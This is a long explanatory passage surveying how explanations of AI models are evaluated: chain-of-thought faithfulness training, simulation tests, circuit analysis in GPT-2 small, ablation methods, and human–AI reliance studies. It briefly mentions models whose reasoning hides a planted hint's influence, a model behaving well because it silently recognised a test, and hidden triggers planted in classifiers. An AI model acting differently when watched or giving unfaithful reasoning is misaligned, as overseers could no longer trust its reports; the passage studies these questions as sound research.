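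In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for written reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to an altered question. When the alteration removed a planted hint, as in the tests with a Stanford professor's opinion, training raised the score for detecting the hint's influence by about 35 points. With a more general set of altered questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

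On two of the four datasets with general alterations, this small improvement came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, not from the reasoning. A predictor that saw only the model's original answer improved too. Accuracy with the explanation can therefore rise because the model has become easier to predict, even if its explanations are no better, which is a good reason to report the gain from adding the explanation.

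### Faithfulness or usefulness

Researchers disagree about what these tests measure. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses unnormalised gain to measure usefulness, and states that explanations can improve prediction without being faithful.

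Under the principle, faithful explanations help with prediction. Unfaithful explanations can help too, so gain is not a reliable measure of faithfulness. Suppose someone says that the film-review classifier checks for "streaming" first, outputs "positive" immediately if it finds the word, and otherwise outputs "positive" only if the review contains "superb" and not "dull". A reader who believes this will predict the output correctly for all eight combinations of words, so the explanation has a normalised gain of 1. But it is unfaithful, because the classifier always adds up the weights of all the listed words, even when the review contains "streaming".

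The error would matter to a developer who wanted to repair the classifier. If she lowered the weight of "streaming" from 3 to 1.5, the sum for "Dull, streaming" would be −0.5, and the classifier would label it negative. She would not expect this from the false account, in which "dull" has no influence once "streaming" is present.

One could reply that the account correctly describes the classifier's criteria, even if it gets the calculation wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* mostly refers to "decision-making criteria", and Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as an experimentally testable claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. This is a reasonable standard for an explanation, but it is weaker than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns the process that led to the output.

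An accurate explanation can also be a poor guide to what a model will do. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but almost useless to a person trying to predict the network's output, and the eight apartment weights had a milder version of the same problem. Sometimes a prediction fails because the reader knows a fact that the model has wrong. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader will expect the model to answer that pigs can too. If the model wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer that they can't, even if the explanation accurately described its reasoning.

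*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also tested how much of the gain depends on a model explaining itself, by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five families, the replacement explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain that self-explanations did.

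Most of the gain, then, doesn't require special knowledge of the model that gave the answer. Models trained on similar data may use similar criteria, in which case another model's explanation could be largely accurate. Or a paragraph defending an answer may simply make predictors less likely to expect a different one. In cases where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% of the time with them. The researchers see this as the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors, but almost any sensible defence of the original answer might have had some of this effect.

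The remaining difference of about 2 to 4 percentage points was consistent across the families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of such knowledge in a related experiment. They trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model's predictions about the other were as accurate as the other's predictions about itself. The tasks differed enough that both results could be right.

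"Usefulness" is also an imperfect name for the gain. Karvonen and colleagues say that predicting the effect of an edit has no value in itself for someone who can make the edit and run the model. They justify their test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised that it was being tested. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model made no better use of it. A gain shows that an explanation gave certain observers information about the model's behaviour on certain inputs. Separate evidence is needed to show that the explanation was faithful or that it helped anyone with another task.

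### People as predictors but not as judges

Jacovi and Goldberg reject people's opinions of explanations as evidence of faithfulness, but they count forward simulation among the existing tests because the person making the prediction doesn't need to know how the model reasoned. That person only has to work out what the explanation implies, and the experimenters compare the prediction with the model's output.

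Some explanations, such as a small decision tree, produce outputs of their own, and a computer can check how often these match the model's. A highlight or a paragraph of text doesn't produce outputs, so a person has to use it to predict the model's output. She can predict correctly even if she finds the explanation absurd. A reader of explanation B might think "streaming" is a ridiculous reason to call a review positive, but if she applies it to "Dull, streaming", she will predict the model's output correctly.

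Using people in this way depends on the model assumption, under which an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Even under this assumption, a wrong prediction counts against the explanation only if the reader drew the right conclusion from it. Chen and colleagues tried to control for this by asking three people about each case and giving them rules for what an explanation implies, but agreement among the three was only moderate on one task and fair on the other.

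Jacovi and Goldberg accept tests of whether an explanation helps people predict the model, but not tests of how well people do their own work with it. They imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though none of the heat-maps showed how the model reached its answer.

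A careless simulation test could give misleading results in the same way. Suppose a heat-map highlights commas when the model is wrong. A reader who has noticed this pattern and sees highlighted commas in a review full of praise will correctly predict that the model's output is "negative". Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test prevents this by showing her the true label and the model's output for the original review from the start. The commas then give her no new information, and she still has to predict the model's output for the edited version.

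## Explanations of a network's internal mechanism

A network's outputs alone can't show which procedure it follows, so some researchers look inside it. In their field, mechanistic interpretability, "interpretable" has another meaning. A model is interpretable for a given behaviour if researchers can identify the internal parts that produce the behaviour and say what each part does.

### Neurons, features and circuits

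The smallest part researchers usually study is a neuron, which computes a single number from its inputs. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for learned features instead. Each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that seems to represent one concept. Language models also contain attention heads, which use attention weights to carry information from one word to another. A circuit is a set of these parts and their connections that produces a particular behaviour.

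Circuits resemble Lipton's decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation of every input, parameter and calculation. A circuit covers only one behaviour and may leave most of the network unexplained, but researchers are expected to test their claims about the circuit by experiment.

We can picture the film-review classifier as a tiny network with one neuron for each listed word. The "streaming" neuron outputs 3 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and a final step adds up the three outputs. Explanations A and B don't describe these neurons, so this standard doesn't apply to them. "This neuron detects 'streaming' and pushes the output towards positive" is a mechanistic explanation. We can test it by intervention, changing an internal part and checking that the output changes as the explanation implies.

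Suppose we set the "streaming" neuron to zero while the classifier processes "A superb film, now streaming". The probability of "positive" falls from 0.982 to 0.731, as expected. We could instead set the neuron to its average output. If half of all reviews mention streaming, that average is 1.5 and the probability falls only to 0.924. We could also copy the neuron's output from another review, which would change nothing if that review also mentioned streaming.

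Researchers call these three methods zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. An average can also be a value that the part never takes, like 1.5 here. Resampling uses only real values, but the result depends on where they come from.

### The indirect-object circuit

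The standard example of a circuit comes from early work on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads that is tiny by present standards. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, which roughly carries out three steps:

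1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.
2. Others steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. "Name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

GPT-2 small scores every possible next word and then converts the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56 between the scores of the two names, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". They then judged the circuit by three criteria.

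A circuit meets the first criterion, **faithfulness**, if it performs about as well as the whole model when researchers remove everything else. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from similar sentences that used three unrelated names. The gap fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left the network's other main components, its MLP layers, running throughout, and the circuit's 26 heads can't do the task without them.

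**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a network has two identical pathways, either of which can produce the answer alone. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but leaves out half the mechanism. Removing the included pathway from both the circuit and the network exposes the omission, because the circuit fails while the network still produces the answer. In a complete circuit, removing any set of parts has about the same effect as removing them from the whole network.

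GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it was still incomplete. It passed when they removed random sets of heads or entire groups, but they then deliberately searched for the worst case and found a set whose removal made the circuit and model differ by 3.09, nearly the whole original gap.

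The third criterion, **minimality**, rules out unnecessary parts. Removing any part should have an effect, at least once some others have been removed. This qualification is needed because removing one of two identical pathways has no effect while the other remains. Every head in the circuit passed, but removing some of them changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads. Removing random sets of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but faithfulness alone would have favoured it over the larger one, because its gap differed from the full model's by only 0.1.

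Later researchers have changed the formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a network with everything removed:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty network's score) / (full network's score − empty network's score)

If the circuit scores 3, the network with everything removed scores 1, and the full network scores 4, faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 2/3, whereas dividing the circuit's score by the full network's gives 3/4. The paper also measures completeness differently, by checking whether removing the circuit lowers the score as much as removing everything.

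All of these versions of faithfulness depend only on which parts researchers keep. If someone relabelled the film-review classifier's "streaming" neuron as a praise detector, the circuit's score would stay the same, although the explanation would be unfaithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The score can also differ from the results of tests that erase input words. Suppose the classifier had a spare "streaming" neuron that took over whenever the first one failed. Deleting the word would silence both neurons and change the output, so highlighting "streaming" would pass an erasure test. But removing only the first neuron would leave the output unchanged, even though the classifier normally uses that neuron.

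### How the method of removal affects the result

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of a misleading intervention. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Researchers often take such a result as evidence that the neurons matter to the answer. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions barely changed the preference, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on the neurons' steady output, but there is no sign that they store information about any particular capital.

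The method of removal can also change which circuit looks best. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also matched the model's answers more often on new prompts. In one task, GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year. On this task, the worse circuit had the higher score in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zeros.

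Some of that difference arises because Geng and colleagues always used resampling to check the answers on new prompts, which favors scores that also use it. The failures under resampling are rarer but harder to dismiss. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because the remaining parts receive altered inputs and stop behaving as they do in the intact network. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings that they selected for this test.

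Other findings hold up better when the replacement method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that has learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum, so that 3 + 3 = 7. Removing certain attention heads made it go back to ordinary addition, whether the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, averages or values chosen for each input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for GPT-2 small's backup heads by removing heads in combination. This method ranked backup heads above other heads at least 94% of the time under four replacement rules, compared with 60% to 75% for removing one head at a time.

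*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that seemed to work slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. The advantage vanished under zero ablation and wasn't statistically significant under mean ablation. A result that holds under several ablation methods is therefore much better evidence than a high score under one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A benchmark can at least make everyone use the same replacements. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes the tasks and the altered inputs that supply replacement values. The tasks are indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

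One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help a model do a task and for finding all the parts that affect its performance on the task, including harmful ones. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that lower the correct name's score. The benchmark therefore has a separate score for each goal. It averages each score over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, so the results don't depend on the choice of one size.

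Random circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small got 0.75 on the score that covers all the parts, where 0 is best, while the best methods got 0.02 or 0.03. For Llama 3.1 on difficult science questions, the best score was 0.18. These are large improvements over chance, but the benchmark can't show which method of removal is right. One search method scored 0.03 on the GPT-2 task when it used values from altered inputs and 0.29 when it used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark uses values from altered inputs to score the circuits.

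The other track tests claims about what internal values represent. Suppose someone claims to have found where a model stores the carried 1 when it adds 17 and 25. We can replace the values there with the ones that appear in the same place when the model adds 30 and 47, which has nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Researchers call this replacement an interchange intervention.

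The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn where to look. Even in the best layer, its interventions on the carried 1 produced the predicted answer only 35% of the time in Gemma 2 and 65% in Llama 3.1. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. On easy science questions, for example, interventions on Gemma 2's representation of the answer worked 70% of the time on average with these features and 82% with neurons. This is disappointing because researchers had hoped the features would be more meaningful units than neurons.

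### Several explanations for one behaviour

Passing a test is weaker evidence for an explanation if incompatible explanations would pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. It could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and then ruling out the case where both are. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. These procedures always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

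Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced its outputs perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. Interchange interventions didn't single out one explanation either, since both algorithms the researchers tested passed perfectly in some part of the network. Tiny networks trained on one task may exaggerate the problem, because networks that learned several tasks had fewer valid explanations. But none of the networks in their main experiments had just one interpretation of its circuits.

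Simplicity may not be enough to choose between equally faithful circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network of two identical pathways, where a circuit containing only the first is as faithful and as small as one containing only the second. Switching the pathways on and off separately helps, because only a circuit with both predicts all the results.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar alternatives in GPT-2. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each chose the right name in every indirect-object sentence. They shared only 96 connections, about 4% of the combined total. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, so both seem important. Chen and colleagues conclude that each is one valid mechanism among many, but I'm not sure the experiment shows this. Their search rewarded low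 overlap between circuits, and they set all the other connections to zero. A perfect score therefore shows that a circuit can do the task in isolation, but the intact network may not use it that way.

Researchers can reach contradictory conclusions even without looking for alternative explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran the same software on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work. The median overlap between two circuits was again 4%. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the EU AI Act, giving its size and the layers it mainly used. Pairs of statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common located it in late layers.

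The 73% includes differences in size, which partly reflect how large a circuit the analyst asked for. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time. The figure for random circuits was higher, at 38%, so the method finds something real, but two auditors could still easily disagree. Mahale also tested whether the different circuits performed the same computation, and found that their behavior agreed barely more than it would by chance. The study covers only one small model and one task.

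Yavuz tested whether a mechanism is unique within a single group of neurons. The test used a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. Giving 12 neurons the values they had when the model was asked for the film's main character made it answer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, and seven or eight in two others. Among similar riddles where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. In those cases, reporting either subset as the only mechanism would leave out the other.

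Interchange interventions have a more basic problem. Before swapping values, researchers need a map of how the network's activations encode each step of the proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it. They also trained complicated maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With these maps, the models passed the test for an indirect-object algorithm 100% of the time.

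In such cases the map performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear maps, which take weighted sums of activations. But then the test relies on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't.

Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change a model's answer may not care that another set of neurons would also have worked. A regulator who asks how a system reached its decision has more reason to care, because two contradictory accounts can't both be true.

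### Accurate circuits and readable ones

The indirect-object circuit is fairly easy to follow when it is described as seven groups of heads with descriptive names, but the version that Geng and colleagues use has 963 individual connections. A developer can't do much with a list of that many connections, and summarising it may not help. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what current methods offer developers, who need something more specific and legible.

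Cutting a circuit down makes it easier to read but usually less accurate. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. One reason is that networks often spread a behaviour over many parts with overlapping roles.

Another approach is to train networks to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes networks trained with most weights forced to zero, which leaves few connections to follow. The circuits are readable, but they aren't fully faithful by a strict test called causal scrubbing. In this test, researchers replace a part's activations with those from any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation says that a neuron only detects whether a name is repeated,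 then swapping in its value from any other sentence with a repeated name should make no difference. This tests the description of each part as well as the choice of parts. The researchers who trained the sparse networks relied mainly on mean ablation, a test they acknowledge is weaker.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive explanations

A short label for a neuron can fit all the available examples and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. In its training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. We could label it "doctor" or "male", and both labels fit the data perfectly. Only the first suggests that the model infers gender from profession, which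 may be an unwanted bias. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse would help show which label is right.

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should hold explanations of a network's internal mechanism to three scientific standards. An explanation should be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism on repeated runs and it holds for other data. They cite a feature that seemed to control a model's refusals in chat transcripts but didn't carry over to ordinary web text. Finally, an explanation should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict how the model will behave on untried inputs.

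They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and attention, and conclude that none meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgements, but some of the experiments above support the conclusion. If any network can pass a test given a sufficiently complicated map, the test can't falsify anything. Mahale's contradictory statements are a failure of reproducibility.

The 2022 circuit did lead to one successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice before the blank. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John instead of Mary had no such effect. The researchers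 admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing about the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it processes them.

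## Whether an explanation helps someone do something

People usually want an explanation to help them do something. A doctor wants to make the right diagnosis, an engineer wants to fix a fault, and a refused borrower wants to get a wrong decision reversed. An explanation is useful to the extent that it improves what they do. To measure this, we compare how well people do a task with and without the explanation, keeping everything else the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation when the people are real users doing their real job.

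### How the measure depends on the task

An engineer looking for a false cue in the film-review classifier gets more help from explanation B, which marks "streaming", than from A, which marks "superb". Experimenters could measure this kind of usefulness by planting faults in several classifiers, then counting the faults that engineers find and the false alarms they raise.

If she then repairs the classifier by setting the weight of "streaming" to zero, we measure success by how many mistakes it makes on new reviews. The classifier now correctly labels "A dull film, now streaming" as negative instead of positive, and it still labels "A superb film, now streaming" as positive.

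An editor who only wants the right label for each review might be better off with A. The label "positive" is correct for "A superb film, now streaming", but B might make her distrust it and change it. Explanations for a borrower contesting a loan refusal would be judged by whether they help get wrong refusals overturned without also getting sound ones overturned.

Explanations have, in some cases, measurably helped people find faults in models and repair them. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition in which people looked for hidden triggers that researchers had planted in image classifiers. People found 49% of the triggers with tools that generate images of what a network responds to, significantly more than with tools that search existing data. Other researchers estimated how much each training example had helped or harmed a robot's performance. They then discarded the harmful examples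 and achieved state-of-the-art results with a third of the data.

### Useful explanations that are false

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat-maps mark random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These heat-maps would help a user spot the classifier's errors without showing how it reached its answers.

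Suppose the classifier labels 100 reviews positive or negative and gets 80 right. Someone who always accepts its labels will also get 80 right. Someone who notices that the heat-maps look sensible exactly when the labels are correct can accept those 80 labels, reverse the other 20, and get all 100 right. The heat-maps have improved her decisions as much as possible, even though all of them are false.

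This shows that we can't infer that explanations were faithful from the fact that people did better with them, an inference Jacovi and Goldberg forbid in their guidelines. They exaggerate slightly when they say that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and whether the model is right will improve performance. If the classifier were right 95% of the time when the heat-map highlighted content words and 70% of the time when it highlighted punctuation, a reader whose own accuracy was 60% should still accept every label, so the heat-maps wouldn't help her.

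Usefulness can still be a separate goal, despite this example. Jacovi and Goldberg call their imaginary system "concretely useful" and think measuring usefulness is important for some purposes. But the system is useful only for deciding when to accept a label. Its heat-maps would not help an engineer repair the classifier, and a defendant who used one to contest a prediction would be arguing about a random word.

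A warning light that came on whenever the classifier was wrong would help the reader just as much as an explanation. So if an experiment finds that heat-maps improve decisions, it is worth checking whether a plain confidence score would too.

### Simplified tasks and stated preferences

Experiments with real tasks are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the model's output or to say which explanation they prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these methods give the same results as a real decision task.

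Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients, and it was right about three times in four. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice.

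People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals over those that listed ingredients, by 62% to 38%, and were right 64% of the time with either type. People who made the decisions preferred the ingredient lists, by 63% to 37%. They also trusted the lists more, but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

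Neither the simplified task nor people's preferences would have revealed this difference. Buçinca and colleagues think it arises because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's decision but can ignore it when judging a meal. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simplified task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

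The explanations did improve decisions. People were right 46% of the time by themselves, 68% with the AI's advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But the AI would have scored about 74% by itself. The experiment shows that simplified tasks can mislead, but it can't show how often they do because it used paid online workers, one topic and a simulated AI. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest that simplified tasks can mislead, since the people who best predicted the model's output made no better use of the model.

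Researchers have also tried replacing human participants with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives the tasks from an earlier human study to models that can read text and images, and checks whether explanations affect them as they affected people. In the human study, people did best when they saw similar cases. On income data, they did worse with heat-map advice than with no advice. On a second task, which used text, the AI models were already so accurate without advice that explanations could improve their accuracy only slightly, so the researchers moved that task to an appendix. This problem is likely to become common as models improve, because a model that does well without help can't show whether an explanation would help a person who needs it.

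### Decisions by people and models together

A person working with a model can do better than the person alone but worse than the model alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call an improvement over the person "augmentation" and an improvement over the better of the two "synergy". In one study they cite, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73% and the combination scored 69%, so there was augmentation but no synergy. The same study found both in classifying birds, where people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%.

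Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give this question less attention.

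The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations.

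Explanations may not have caused those gains. The experiments that included them may have differed in other ways. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of factors they tested, and they treat the finding as exploratory. Even if explanations did cause the gains, they may only have made people follow the AI more often. When the AI is better than the person at the task, following it more will raise their score whether or not they understand anything.

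Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the earlier results are too pessimistic because most experiments never told people whether their answers were right. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had given participants this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. When they had both, the combination did better by 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and has an uncertainty range from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment had varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else may explain the difference.

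If feedback does help, it may do so without helping people understand the model. Someone would need feedback to discover that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer. Berger and colleagues suggest that people use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable.

An explanation is also unlikely to help if it tells people what they already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments by estimating how much information explanations could add to people's own judgement. All three types of explanation improved decisions about whether hotel reviews were fake. Explanations barely helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the reanalysis found that they contained almost nothing relevant that people weren't already using. A reader can see that "A superb film, now streaming" is positive without having the word "superb" pointed out.

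### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as following a model's advice. The two can differ, as they did for the people who trusted the ingredient lists more but made better use of the similar meals. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore measures what people do in a fact-checking task separately from how much they say they rely on the AI.

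More reliance isn't always better. Researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. The rate of appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a person follows 70% of its correct advice and 70% of its wrong advice. She acts appropriately in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of cases. If an explanation raises both rates to 80%, she acts appropriately in 68% of cases.

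Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several types of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each type of data. But the researchers found no sign that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was right. They warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

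Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this ability directly. They showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to problems that few of them could have solved, taken from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material with the answers. The table's rates for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's other figures.

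| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the model's full reasoning led to as many correct judgements as arguments on both sides did. The full reasoning and the one-sided arguments both raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. These results support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong, and that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative. The two-sided arguments do look best for someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting mistakes,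 but with about 200 judgements per group, several of these differences could be due to chance.

Participants rated the full reasoning and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, even though the full reasoning tied for best at helping them judge that answer. Again, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how much it helped them.

Other experiments have also had trouble improving people's judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the explanations of those answers contained visible inconsistencies. In a trial with 400 people, three measures intended to make them more careful, including a permanent warning, reduced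 excessive reliance in some cases but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

### Judging research by what it enables

Orgad and colleagues want to apply the standard of usefulness to all interpretability research, including work on circuits and features. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Other researchers use "actionable" more narrowly, for explanations that show people how to get a different outcome, such as by raising their income to qualify for a loan.

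Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. For the film-review classifier, "highlights may help with debugging" scores low on both. "Set the weight of 'streaming' to zero" is concrete, and it becomes validated when someone makes the change and the classifier then makes fewer mistakes on new reviews.

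Orgad and colleagues rate the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small low on both dimensions and treat it as groundwork for later research. Proposals for using explanations to check scientific models are often concrete but untested. Methods for editing facts stored in a model score high on both dimensions, as does a project in which researchers extracted chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players.

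They blame the shortage of such work partly on incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers for new methods without asking for an application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

Orgad and colleagues make their strongest argument against what they call "grading on a curve". Researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods. But a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour can also rewrite the prompt or train the model further, and needs to know whether looking inside the model works better than either.

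Orgad and colleagues also claim that practical success is evidence that an insight reflects how the model really works. This is sometimes true. If someone correctly predicts the effect of changing one weight, that is good evidence about the weight. But the random-punctuation system shows why we can't conclude that an explanation is faithful just because it helps doctors make better decisions. Orgad and colleagues list faithfulness as a separate criterion for explanations of a model's mechanism, which seems wise.

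### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the kind of comparison that Orgad and colleagues ask for. It tests ways of steering a language model, which means making it bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. One way is to find a sparse-autoencoder feature with a matching label and strengthen it inside the model. The plain alternatives are to add an instruction to the prompt or to finetune the model (train it further on examples).

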